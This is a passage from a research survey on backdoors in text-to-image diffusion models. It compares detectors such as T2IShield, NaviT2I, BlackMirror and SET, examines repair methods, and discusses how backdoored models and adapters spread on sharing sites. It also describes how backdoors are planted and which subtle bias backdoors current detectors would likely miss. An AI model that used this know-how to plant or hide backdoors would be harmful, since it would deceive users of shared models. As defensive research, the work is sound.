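No published work appears to have tested Nightshade or Naseh and colleagues' word-pair biases on Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX. There also seem to be no published tests of any backdoor in HiDream-I1, which has four text encoders, or Qwen-Image, another recent transformer model. The word-pair attack would probably work on these models to some extent, because it needs only captioned pictures and the ordinary training loss, but its strength is much harder to predict. A larger encoder might separate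 "doctor reading" from "doctor" more cleanly, so that less of the bias leaks into prompts with only one of the two words, which would make the backdoor harder to find.

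## Detecting backdoored prompts and models, 2024 to 2026

A backdoor in a classifier sends many inputs to the same label, and some defences look for this. Neural Cleanse (2019) takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that label to almost any image. For most labels, this pattern is large. If it is small for one label, such as a little yellow square, the defender has probably found the attacker's target and an approximation of the trigger.

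An image generator has no list of labels that a defender can test as possible targets. The target could be a cat, a watercolour style, a logo or an older face, so the defender doesn't know which one to look for. The trigger is also harder to find, because a computer can improve a pattern of pixels by small adjustments, but a prompt consists of separate tokens, with no intermediate values between "dog" and "cat".

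Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, consider it infeasible to check every token for a backdoor. In their timing tests, Stable Diffusion took 14 seconds to make a picture. CLIP's dictionary has about 49,000 tokens, so making one picture for each would take eight days. A company could run it for that long, but someone would then have to recognise the attacker's target among 49,000 pictures without knowing what it was. Making one picture for every pair of tokens would take more than 500 years.

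Triggers in the starting noise are easier to detect because the defender knows what distribution the noise should have. Wang and colleagues report that a detector called DisDet finds nearly all of them by comparing the noise with that distribution. DisDet can't find triggers in the prompt because they don't change the noise.

Most detectors for text-to-image models check prompts one at a time while the model is in use, and flag any that the model responds to abnormally. They can protect a running service, but they can't reveal a backdoor before release unless a tester happens to enter the trigger. Researchers judge these detectors by their detection rate, the share of triggered prompts they flag, and their false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary prompts they flag.

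### A trigger that dominates the attention maps

In an ordinary prompt containing "dog" and "umbrella", the two words' cross-attention maps are strongest in different parts of the picture. When Wang and colleagues added a trigger, the other words' maps became similar to the trigger's map. They think this happens because a trigger has to suppress the rest of the prompt to produce the attacker's picture.

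T2IShield comes in two versions. The simpler one measures how much the maps differ from each other:

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map for token i, averaged over all generation steps, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. A low F means the maps look alike, so the detector flags any prompt that scores below a fixed threshold. The other version computes how the maps vary together and passes the result to a linear classifier. The researchers trained that classifier on 3,000 ordinary and 3,000 triggered prompts, so this version needs examples of backdoors. Both versions need access to the model's internals.

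The team tested T2IShield on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two attacks, Struppek's altered text encoder and VillanDiffusion's caption triggers. The paper reports precision, the share of flagged prompts that really contain a trigger, instead of false-alarm rates. If each test used equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, as the test set as a whole did, the false-alarm rates follow from the precision:

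| Attack | Simple version: detected | Simple version: false alarms | Trained version: detected | Trained version: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text encoder | 98% | 8% | 86% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96% | about 50% | 95% | 24% |

The simple version flagged about half of the ordinary prompts in the VillanDiffusion test. The trained version did better there, but it depends on being trained on a similar attack. When trained only on VillanDiffusion, it found 68% of the altered encoder's triggers, down from 86%.

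T2IShield's detection step adds very little computing time. The simple version took 0.009 seconds per prompt and the trained version 0.036 seconds, compared with 14 seconds to generate the picture. Finding the trigger word takes longer, about 39 seconds. The software splits a flagged prompt in half, generates a picture from one half at a time, and keeps a half whose picture resembles the original picture. It repeats this until one token is left. If neither half gives a similar picture, it treats the detection as a false alarm.

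The same team later developed Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), which follows attention from step to step instead of averaging it. According to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, DAA looks for an unusual pattern over time in the attention to the prompt's end marker.

### Words that change too much inside the network

NaviT2I (2025), whose lead developer was Zhai, who had earlier built BadT2I, masks the words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much the network's neuron activity changes in the early steps of generation. Masking an important word such as "dog" should change the activity a lot, so NaviT2I adjusts each change for how far the masking shifts the prompt's meaning and looks for a word with a larger effect than its meaning explains. An invisible character with no meaning should have almost no effect, so it stands out if it turns a dog into a cat.

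NaviT2I sets its threshold from the scores of clean prompts, so the defender needs no examples of backdoors, but does need access to the network's internal activity. Longer prompts take more computation because they have more words to mask, though the software doesn't have to finish an image for each masked word. The later papers that compare NaviT2I with other detectors don't report its running time.

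In one of those comparisons, of eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, NaviT2I detected 85% of the triggered prompts on average, with a false-alarm rate of 9%. It did worst on EvilEdit, where it detected 62% and the trigger was the ordinary phrase "beautiful cat".

### Comparing the picture with the request

UFID works without access to a model's attention maps or neurons, which customers of an online image service can't read. It checks whether the pictures stay too similar when the prompt varies slightly. This works when the attacker's target is one fixed picture. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured an average similarity of 0.94 among pictures from VillanDiffusion prompts with a trigger and 0.82 among pictures from prompts without one. For BadT2I's dog-and-cat backdoor, the values were nearly equal, at 0.76 and 0.75, because pictures of cats vary about as much as pictures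 of dogs.

BlackMirror, which appeared in March 2026, looks for mismatches between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture five times, and the software keeps those that appear on at least three of the lists. It treats any object found in only the prompt or only the picture as suspicious.

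Most suspects are innocent, such as a tree behind a dog. BlackMirror therefore removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five new pictures and checks whether the mismatch persists. For an object o that the prompt didn't mention, the score is

s(o) = (1/N) · Σᵢ pᵢ(o)

where N is the number of new pictures and pᵢ(o) is the probability that the vision-language model gives to "yes" when the software asks whether picture i contains o. For a missing object, the score uses the probability of "no". BlackMirror flags the prompt if any score exceeds 0.999, so the mismatch has to appear in practically every picture. Without this second stage, the average false-alarm rate was 93%.

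Two parallel checks cover other kinds of target. One tests whether part of the picture looks pasted in, and the other tests whether the picture has one of six artistic styles that the prompt didn't request.

Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror and several other detectors on the same eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first number in each cell is the detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate:

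| Backdoor | BlackMirror | UFID | NaviT2I | T2IShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I: dog to cat | 90% / 14% | 76% / 52% | 80% / 4% | 31% / 27% |
| EvilEdit: cat to zebra | 86% / 10% | 67% / 38% | 62% / 18% | 43% / 73% |
| Personalization: dog to cat | 96% / 0% | 74% / 52% | 92% / 8% | 63% / 67% |
| Altered text encoder: dog to cat | 100% / 4% | 100% / 60% | 94% / 10% | 66% / 53% |
| VillanDiffusion: fixed image | 100% / 28% | 83% / 0% | 88% / 14% | 89% / 27% |
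| BadT2I: patch | 96% / 16% | 84% / 60% | 92% / 6% | 18% / 36% |
| Altered text encoder: black-and-white | 100% / 20% | 65% / 68% | 86% / 8% | 32% / 48% |
| BadT2I: black-and-white | 96% / 28% | 88% / 60% | 84% / 6% | 4% / 32% |
| Average | 95% / 15% | 80% / 49% | 85% / 9% | 43% / 45% |

BlackMirror found more triggers than NaviT2I but also raised more false alarms. T2IShield did no better than chance on average. The paper's text says BlackMirror's false-alarm rate on object attacks is below 5%, but its results show higher rates for BadT2I and EvilEdit. The paper mentions 200 prompts for each backdoor, but BlackMirror's percentages fit a test of about 50, so one prompt could change a false-alarm rate by three or four points.

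BlackMirror performed similarly in a second round with other targets, averaging 90% detection and 11% false alarms. The exception was BadT2I's change from motorbikes to bicycles, where it detected only 52%. The researchers named the target "bike", which can mean either vehicle, so the language model may have accepted many of the bicycles as what the user asked for.

Li and colleagues also found CLIP scores of little use for detection. The average score was 0.3206 for ordinary prompts and 0.3190 for BadT2I prompts that triggered a black-and-white photo.

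BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 24.0 for UFID, a difference the paper calls negligible. But BlackMirror adds a lot of time compared with using no detector, because the service has to make five extra pictures for each one the user requests.

### Strengthening and weakening attention

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, from April 2026, returns to cross-attention, but disturbs it deliberately instead of just observing it. The method, called SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ:

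R_λ = softmax(λ · QKᵀ / √d) · V

With λ = 1, the network works as usual. A larger λ concentrates each position's attention on the tokens it already favours, and a smaller one spreads it more evenly. SET records how far the output moves from its normal value:

D(λ) = mean squared difference between R_λ and R₁

An example with two tokens shows what this measures. If their attention scores are a and b, their weights are p₁ and p₂ and their values are v₁ and v₂, then the output at λ = 1 changes at the rate

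p₁ · p₂ · (a − b) · (v₁ − v₂)

The output changes most when both tokens receive attention, their scores differ and they contribute different content. A backdoor can alter any of these, so the output may change more or less for a triggered prompt than for an ordinary one, depending on the attack.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* includes a theorem about this difference. Close to λ = 1, the average D(λ) is roughly Γ(λ − 1)², and triggered and ordinary prompts separate if their values of Γ differ. The theorem assumes that the values differ and doesn't prove that a backdoor must cause this. SET also uses factors from 0.2 to 20, far from the region the theorem describes. The evidence for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

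SET requires full access to the model and 1,000 clean prompts. For each prompt, the software runs the first five generation steps once normally and once with each of five factors, then combines the changes in several layers into one list of numbers. It learns a region that contains most of the clean prompts and flags any prompt outside it. The paper gives no running time, but the six runs total 30 steps, over half the work of generating a typical 50-step picture.

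The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and everyday captions, half of them with triggers. The hardest of the five attacks was IBA, whose trigger is the structure of a sentence. The table gives the share of prompts that each detector classified correctly, with the version of T2IShield and DAA that had the better average:

| Attack | T2IShield | DAA | NaviT2I | UFID | SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
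| Altered text encoder | 98.4% | 94.3% | 88.2% | 50.1% | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 86.8% | 85.5% | 93.2% | 99.8% | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 97.0% | 98.0% | 93.1% | 50.1% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 49.7% | 65.0% | 61.2% | 51.8% | 65.1% |
| IBA | 49.2% | 48.6% | 52.1% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Average | 76.2% | 78.3% | 77.6% | 60.4% | 84.8% |

SET had the best average, but its 64.9% on IBA is still poor. With equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, that figure means the detection rate was only about 30 points higher than the false-alarm rate. The paper emphasises AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. SET's AUROC on IBA was 92.9%, so it mostly scored triggered prompts higher than ordinary ones, but the boundary it learned from clean prompts was in the wrong place.

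SET is also fragile. Its average AUROC was 95.1% when trained on 1,000 clean prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5% with 1,200, which is worse than guessing. Using the first three steps instead of five reduced the AUROC to 42.0%. The paper suggests that extra clean prompts can make the normal region too large, but a useful detector should tolerate 200 more clean prompts. The chosen settings may just happen to suit these attacks, and a defender without triggered prompts to test on couldn't find the right ones.

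### Learning how ordinary generation proceeds

The detectors above look for a particular sign of a backdoor, such as similar attention maps. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* (September 2026) instead models how generation normally proceeds from one step to the next.

At each step t, the software summarises the state of the generator in a list of numbers, r_t. The list describes the attention weights (for example, how concentrated they are), the unfinished picture (for example, how abruptly it is changing) and the noise estimate. A small network learns from clean prompts to predict the next list. For a new prompt, the detector measures the prediction error:

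E_t = (1/d) · ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where r̂_{t+1} is the prediction and d is the length of the list. It averages the error over short windows of steps and uses the worst window as the prompt's score, so that a brief disturbance doesn't disappear in the average of the whole run. The threshold is the average score of clean prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

The method needs full access to the model and some clean prompts, but no examples of backdoors. Besides the altered text encoder, the team tested it on four attacks in Stable Diffusion 1.5. MasqLoRA hides a backdoor in a small add-on file, and STEBA is a faster way to plant one by fine-tuning. STEDF, a detector from the team that developed STEBA, looks for patterns in the weights and in the timing of their effects. Each test used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 ordinary prompts, and the table gives the share classified correctly:

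| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | STEDF | Normal dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 71.5% | 84.8% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| EvilEdit | 62.5% | 85.3% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| MasqLoRA | 68.1% | 81.3% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| STEBA | 52.7% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 89.3% | 96.8% |

Li and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates separately, but their accuracy figures set upper limits on them. With equal numbers of backdoored and clean prompts, an accuracy of 99.0% means a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, and 96.8% means at most 6.4%. On SDXL, the accuracy was between 97.2% and 98.7%.

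The three kinds of measurement were far more useful together than alone. Against BadT2I, combining them gave an accuracy of 99.0%, compared with 63.5% for attention alone, 59.5% for the unfinished picture and 58.7% for the noise estimate. Measurements from the middle of the generation process were the most informative, whereas SET and NaviT2I concentrate on the beginning.

The detector can also find the trigger by replacing each word in turn with words that mean little, such as "the" or "of", and checking whether the score falls. It identified every token of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of those with a whole-sentence trigger. The paper gives no running time for detection or for this search, which must run the model again for every replacement.

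### One attack, different scores

All three 2026 papers include EvilEdit with the trigger "beautiful cat", but their results differ sharply. NaviT2I classified 61.2% of the prompts correctly in the test of SET and 94.8% in the test of normal dynamics. The two versions of T2IShield scored 42.4% and 49.7% in the SET test, while T2IShield scored 85.3% in the normal dynamics test. For BadT2I, *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* reports an accuracy of up to 97.0% for T2IShield, but in the BlackMirror test T2IShield found at most 31% of the triggers.

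The prompts may explain some of this. The test of SET used everyday captions, while the test of normal dynamics used the often longer prompts that people had given to image generators. The versions of Stable Diffusion also differed, as did some of the targets, and each team had to set the thresholds for its competitors' detectors. These differences make it unsafe to rank detectors across papers. Even within one paper, the comparison may favour the new method, since its developers know best how to tune it. Neither of the two later papers tested BlackMirror.

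Papers on newer attacks report that these attacks evade several existing detectors. One such paper is *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, which describes a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning instead of fixed words.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

In most of these tests, about half of the prompts contained a trigger. In ordinary use, nearly all prompts are harmless, so even with a modest false-alarm rate, most alarms are false, and all of them are if the model has no backdoor. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger. With BlackMirror's average rates, a service would get about 158 false alarms for every trigger it caught. A detector with 98.2% accuracy and errors split evenly between false alarms and missed triggers would give about 18.

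A service could respond to an alarm by, for example, rewording the prompt instead of refusing the request, a defence that *PEPPER* (2025) develops. A pattern in the alarms can also help show whether the model itself has a backdoor. Random false alarms should involve many different words, so if the search for a trigger keeps returning the same phrase, that phrase is worth testing more closely against a clean model.

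### Would a detector notice a red tie?

These detectors appear not to have been tested in published work on a backdoor that changes only what the prompt leaves open, such as Naseh and colleagues' bald president in a red tie or their shift towards older people. The closest tests use backdoors that add a patch or style, since a black-and-white picture of a dog still shows the dog that the user asked for. BlackMirror detected at least 96% of these backdoors in its main test, but it uses separate questions to check for patches and styles. Whether a detector would catch changes to ties or ages can only be inferred from how it works.

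T2IShield would probably miss both. It relies on the trigger suppressing the other words in the prompt, but a backdoored model still has to draw a president who is writing, so those words should keep distinct attention maps.

NaviT2I might detect the tie. If the model adds it only when a prompt contains both "president" and "writing", masking "writing" removes the tie as well as the act of writing, a larger change than the word's meaning explains. But a tie covers a small part of the picture, and the early steps that NaviT2I examines mostly determine the overall layout, so the tie, like a change in age, might be faint at that stage.

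According to the theory behind the normal-dynamics detector, if its prediction error on an ordinary step is at most η and the backdoor shifts that step by δ, the error on a triggered step is at least δ − η. The detector is therefore certain to separate the two only if δ is more than twice η. A backdoor that produces an old face may need hardly any shift, because the clean model drew an old person in 43.9% of its pictures for the same kind of prompt. It also drew the red tie and bald head, though less often, at 12.0%. SET faces a similar difficulty, although the trigger words might still produce an unusual response when it changes the attention scores. Testing both detectors on Naseh and colleagues' models could show whether they detect such backdoors.

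BlackMirror might list the tie as an object that the prompt didn't mention. To raise an alarm, it would then need to find a tie in practically all five new pictures. The backdoored model produced the full target 64.6% of the time, and at that rate all five would show it in only about 11% of cases. Ties alone are probably more common than the full target, but BlackMirror doesn't check whether the tie is red, and a clean model may also put most presidents in ties. The detector has no clean model to compare with, so it could raise the same alarm for both.

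It would almost certainly miss the shift in age. Its questions cover objects, pasted regions and six styles, and a picture of an old man eating matches a request for a man eating. Adding a question about age wouldn't be enough. The backdoored model drew an old person in 68.8% of its pictures, and a rule that requires the same answer for nearly every picture would rarely flag that. A tester would have to compare rates over many pictures, much as Jang and colleagues suggest inspecting images as a set to find a repeated logo.

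## Side effects, persistence and removal, 2023 to 2026

A backdoored model should match the clean one whenever the trigger is absent. Researchers usually test this with an average over thousands of everyday captions, as Struppek and colleagues did for their altered text encoders. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) found that such averages can hide failures on prompts about the target itself. They used Struppek's method to plant a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a black-and-white photo as the target. A request for "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, then produced a cat in colour.

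### Damage close to the target

Chen and Zhu call this semantic drift, and measure it by comparing the clean encoder τ with the backdoored encoder τ̂ on the same prompt y:

drift(y) = 1 − cos(τ(y), τ̂(y))

A drift score of zero means that a prompt's encoding still points in its old direction. The test used 120 prompts close to the target, such as a greyscale photo of a bridge, and 120 with a neutral word such as "photo" instead. None contained the trigger. When the target was black-and-white, the encodings of the close prompts drifted 9.43 times as much on average as those of the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 when the target was a blurry photo and 1.50 when it was a dog.

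Neutral prompts hardly drifted, so a drift nine times as large could still be small, and the pictures are better evidence. Chen and Zhu generated each picture with both models from the same starting noise, and used an unaltered CLIP model to score how well it matched its prompt. With the black-and-white backdoor, scores for prompts close to the target fell by as much as 0.10, a third of their usual value, while scores for neutral prompts barely changed. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). They saw a similar pattern when they poisoned "dog" with pictures of cats, as in Nightshade, and prompts for cats also produced worse pictures.

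This would not show up in an average over everyday captions. If one caption in 1,000 asks for a black-and-white photo, a drop of 0.10 on each of those captions lowers the overall average by 0.0001.

The explanation starts from the attack's two losses, which pull triggered prompts towards the target's encoding while holding ordinary prompts in place. Let Δ(y) = τ̂(y) − τ(y) be the shift that the backdoor causes, y₀ a prompt for the target, and δ a small change in its meaning. Then

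Δ(y₀ + δ) ≈ Δ(y₀) + Jδ

where the matrix J describes how quickly the shift changes around y₀. Chen and Zhu argue that the target itself moves little, so Δ(y₀) is small, but its neighbours have to make room for the triggered prompts, so Jδ is large. The formula would hold for any smooth change to an encoder, so the argument depends on their measurements. Near the target, small changes in wording did alter the shift more than elsewhere, and the shifts lay mostly along a few directions. This explains where the damage occurs, but not why a request for black and white should come out in colour.

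The evidence is much weaker for objects. With the dog backdoor, the CLIP scores of related and unrelated prompts did not differ significantly (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu still report severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts, but their figures barely support this. The worst 5% of dog prompts lost at least 0.026, and the worst 5% of unrelated prompts lost at least 0.023. For the worst 1%, the minimum loss was slightly larger among unrelated prompts.

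The damage also depends on which part of the model the attacker alters. Chen and Zhu planted a black-and-white backdoor by Textual Inversion, which only adds an entry to the encoder's dictionary, and most prompts close to the target scored as well as before. They didn't test backdoors in the denoising network, where side effects can be far worse, as in Huang and colleagues' DreamBooth attack.

A claim that clean behaviour is unchanged therefore needs a separate test on prompts about the target. A tester who doesn't know the target could run the same prompts through the suspect encoder and the official version and look for the prompts where their outputs differ most, although someone who has the official encoder can usually restore it instead.

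### When several people plant backdoors in one model

As people retrain and share models, one model can collect backdoors from attackers who don't know about each other. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the T2IShield team) simulated this with eight attackers and 50 to 500 object swaps. As swaps accumulated, most existing backdoor methods performed worse. EvilEdit still worked in some cases, but the model increasingly failed at ordinary prompts and its FID rose sharply. VillanDiffusion's success rate was close to zero in most settings. Altered text encoders, BAGM and Nightshade did better with few swaps, but their results were uneven. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to conflicting training signals, which pull the same weights and attention maps in different directions.

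They also planted backdoors by six different methods in Stable Diffusion 1.5, one after another, and followed what happened to one of them. People judged the pictures:

| Position of the backdoor | Attack success rate | Ordinary prompts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in the model | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Last of six | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Fourth of six | 93.4% | 96.3% |
| First of six | 89.2% | 91.3% |

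Backdoors added after the one in this table weakened it, while those added before it made little difference. Wang and colleagues designed this backdoor to withstand interference, so its loss of about ten points is close to a best case for the attacker. Four of the five older methods often showed clear drops when other backdoors were added after them. Adding backdoors is not a useful defence, though, because the model ends up with several of them and produces worse images from ordinary prompts.

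### How long a backdoor lasts

Most people who train a downloaded model further want to teach it a style or a subject, and aren't trying to remove a backdoor. BadT2I tested whether such training would remove its patch backdoor anyway. After 10,000 steps on ordinary captioned pictures, the mean squared error between the corner of a triggered picture and the target patch was 0.068, which the paper considers low.

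They then added the trigger to some of the captions but left the pictures normal. The patch faded gradually when the trigger was at a random position, but when it was at the start of the caption, as in the attack, the error quickly rose to the clean model's level. Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*. They took a model with a patch backdoor and trained it on the original pictures, paired with captions containing the trigger. Afterwards, 97% of the pictures it generated from prompts with the trigger were clean.

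Whether a backdoor survives further training seems to depend less on the amount of training than on whether the training data pairs the trigger with normal pictures. A rare trigger, such as one of Naseh and colleagues' word pairs, almost never appears in someone else's training data, and further training doesn't change a backdoor in a frozen text encoder. The studies don't show which attack lasts longest, because they use different measures and amounts of training.

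Some poisoned examples may also resist deliberate removal, which is the subject of the 2025 workshop paper *It is hard to unlearn dogged backdoor samples in diffusion models*. *Backdoor Sentinel* cites it to support the claim that pruning, editing and retraining only partly remove backdoors and make the pictures noticeably worse.

### Rewording every prompt

A service can also leave the backdoor in place and try to keep the trigger from reaching the model. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes software that changes each prompt slightly before the text encoder receives it. The software first replaces look-alike foreign letters with Latin ones. It then swaps some words for synonyms or translates them, and adds or deletes a few characters, so that "beautiful car" might become "beautful car". The defender doesn't need to know or detect the trigger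 beforehand.

They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and counted an attack as successful if a CLIP model assigned the picture to the target's class:

| Attack and trigger | Success before | Success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text encoder, either of two foreign letters | 100% | 0% | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 38.0 | 31.1 |
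| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.9 | 31.1 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.9 | 22.7 |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.7 | 26.1 |

The method works because the first two attacks change how the model encodes one exact string. After the Textual Inversion attack, the encoding of "beautiful car" was close to that of the chow chow, but the encoding of "beautiful automobile" had not changed. VillanDiffusion does not change the encoder. It retrains the denoising network, which may also respond to text that resembles the trigger.

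Chew and colleagues take the fall in FID as a sign that the changes harm a prompt's meaning only to an acceptable degree. But FID is calculated without the prompt, so the table doesn't show how often users got what they asked for.

Rewording the prompt should also work less well against a backdoor that responds to meaning. BadT2I's object backdoor worked on "puppy" as well as "dog", so swapping "dog" for a synonym would probably not have helped. The rewording would have to disrupt the trigger, but with a trigger such as "doctor" and "reading", any rewording that keeps the user's meaning may also keep the trigger.

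### Unlearning a trigger that the defender knows

A defender who knows the trigger can leave it out and use the backdoored model as its own clean reference. In Spatial Attention Unlearning, Jha and colleagues run the model on prompts with and without the trigger, and compare the latents. The difference between the two averages shows what the trigger adds:

h_trigger = μ_with − μ_without

The software searches each new picture for regions that resemble this difference. It replaces them with material from the latent made without the trigger, makes a weaker correction around the edges, and blurs the result slightly.

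Jha and colleagues tested the method on BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tried it on just over 100 pictures, and it removed the patch from all of them. An existing method for erasing concepts cleaned only 20%. They don't give the backdoor's success rate before the repair, but the BadT2I paper reported rates of 88.5% to 98.8% for such patches. On CLIP-IQA, an automatic rating of how good an image looks, the average rose from 0.650 with the patch to 0.702 after the repair, though part of that gain may come from the missing patch. When the backdoor made the whole picture black and white, there was no one region to replace, and the method corrected the pictures only partly.

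The method's practical value is doubtful because its replacement material comes from a run without the trigger, and a defender who can make that run already has a normal image. The paper's steps also change the image during generation without changing the model's weights, so any copy of the model still contains the backdoor.

*Sealing The Backdoor* (2025), from the same team, instead changes the weights through distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, the teacher is the backdoored model given a prompt without the trigger, and the student is the same model given the prompt with the trigger. The student learns to match the teacher's noise estimates and cross-attention maps. Struppek and colleagues had used a similar arrangement to plant a backdoor, with a clean encoder as the teacher. To remove a backdoor with *Sealing The Backdoor*, the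 defender needs to know the trigger but doesn't need a separate clean model.

Both methods suit triggers that a defender can delete without changing the request, such as an invisible character. If the trigger is the combination of "professor" and "cinematic", deleting either word changes the request. Deleting only "cinematic" also wouldn't give a clean reference, because "professor" alone set off most of the bias in Naseh and colleagues' model. A student model trained to copy the teacher's output for that shortened prompt would learn most of the bias again.

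Erasing the trigger may also leave semantic drift behind. Chen and Zhu argue this about T2IShield's repair, which edits the model so that the trigger behaves like an empty prompt. They didn't measure drift after a repair, but their reasoning is plausible because an edit aimed at the trigger wouldn't necessarily return "greyscale photo" to its old encoding. They suggest retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts.

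### Repair from a single flagged prompt

*Backdoor Sentinel* (first posted in February 2026) combines detection with a repair that doesn't require anyone to identify the trigger. Its detector uses the noise estimates that the network makes anyway as it generates a picture. With e_t for the estimate at step t, it computes

C_t = mean squared difference between e_t and e_{t−1}

In ordinary generation, C_t follows a steady course. A backdoor pushes the picture off this course, and C_t jumps at some steps. The detector flags a prompt if, at any step it checks,

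C_t > μ_t + k_t · σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of C_t over 500 clean prompts. The factor k_t is larger at steps where clean prompts vary little, which prevents false alarms late in generation. An outside auditor can run this test from a log of noise estimates without seeing the weights. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it classified 86.1% of prompts correctly on average over five backdoors, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I. It did worst on EvilEdit (74.4%) and DreamBooth personalization (74.9%).

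For the repair, a language model extends one flagged prompt into 100 longer ones that all contain the original wording, and so the trigger. A reference model without the backdoor and the backdoored model each draw a picture for every prompt. The backdoored network then trains on the loss

L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, τ(y⁺)) − ε‖² + λ · cos(ε_θ(x_t, t, τ(y⁺)), ε_θ(x′_t, t, τ(y⁺)))

Here y⁺ is one of the 100 prompts, x_t is the reference picture with noise ε added, and x′_t is the backdoored model's picture with the same noise added. The first term pairs the trigger with normal pictures, as in the training that erased BadT2I's patch. The second pushes apart the network's noise estimates for the two pictures. A correct network would give the same estimate for both, since the noise is the same, so pushing the estimates apart makes the network worse at producing the attacker's picture. Training covers only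 the part of the generation process where the detector found jumps, and takes about three minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

The next table compares this repair with REFACT and UCE, two editing methods that require the trigger to be known. REFACT edits the text encoder, and UCE edits the cross-attention weights. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the FID on prompts without the trigger. FID here compares the generated images with those of a clean model rather than with real photographs.

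| Backdoor | Before repair | REFACT | UCE | Noise-consistency repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% / 39.3 | 0.5% / 39.4 | 0.8% / 128.5 | 0% / 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% / 41.2 | 74.5% / 41.2 | 0.1% / 46.7 | 0% / 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% / 36.3 | 37.3% / 36.8 | 0.6% / 112.4 | 4% / 44.4 |
| DreamBooth personalization | 92.9% / 54.8 | 81.7% / 54.8 | 91.4% / 73.3 | 2% / 35.1 |
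| Average | 84.9% / 42.9 | 48.5% / 43.0 | 23.2% / 90.2 | 1.5% / 42.4 |

The new repair was the only one that worked on all four backdoors. Image quality, measured by FID, got worse for three of the four, by 4 to 8 points. The average FID stayed flat because the DreamBooth attack had badly damaged the model, and the repair undid much of that damage. For a known one-token trigger, REFACT removed the backdoor almost as well, with hardly any loss of quality.

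The EvilEdit attack shows why erasing a trigger can be the wrong repair. It made "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. Erasing the trigger with UCE stopped the zebras but also made the phrase meaningless, and the pictures stayed far from a clean model's, with an FID of 116.1 on triggered prompts. The new repair uses a reference picture of a dog to help the network relearn what the phrase should produce, and its FID was 60.1.

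The reference model in these tests was clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, which the attacks had started from. A service that had this model could simply switch to it, unless the service wanted to keep abilities it had added by further training. A test on SDXL, again with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference, is closer to the situation of a service that wants to keep such abilities. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% for both BadT2I backdoors, from 65.1% to 5.5% for EvilEdit and from 98.6% to 2.5% for DreamBooth. FID on ordinary prompts rose by 0.1 to 6.4 points.

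The repair can start only after someone has entered the trigger and the detector has caught it. The defender must also confirm that the reference model behaves normally on the flagged prompt. *Backdoor Sentinel* suggests looking at a few of the reference model's pictures. A few pictures are enough to reveal a backdoor that swaps a dog for a zebra, but not to rule out one that makes old people more common.

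## Distribution, recorded cases and effects on viewers

Most people who download an image model have no reason to suspect that it contains a backdoor. Whether a backdoor reaches the public depends on how models spread and what people check along the way, and any harm it then does depends on how viewers respond to the images.

### How image models spread

According to Hugging Face (2026), its platform reached 13 million users, more than two million public models and over 500,000 public datasets in 2025, across all kinds of AI. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 50,000 text-to-image models there. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the old models that backdoor researchers favour, was still widely used outside that research, with more than 3 million downloads a month compared with 1.1 million for Flux.1-Dev.

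Civitai specialises in image generation. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 232,164 items published there between November 2022 and January 2025. About 4% were complete models and 94% were adapters, the small files of weight changes that users add to a base model. *When LoRA Betrays* showed with MasqLoRA that an adapter is big enough to hold a backdoor. Li and colleagues note in the TWIST paper that people also download separate text encoders from both sites. An altered encoder could therefore easily reach users.

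*Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 868,069 adapters trained on Civitai in a month. Most presumably stay private, since the monthly figure is nearly four times the number of items published in the site's first 27 months.

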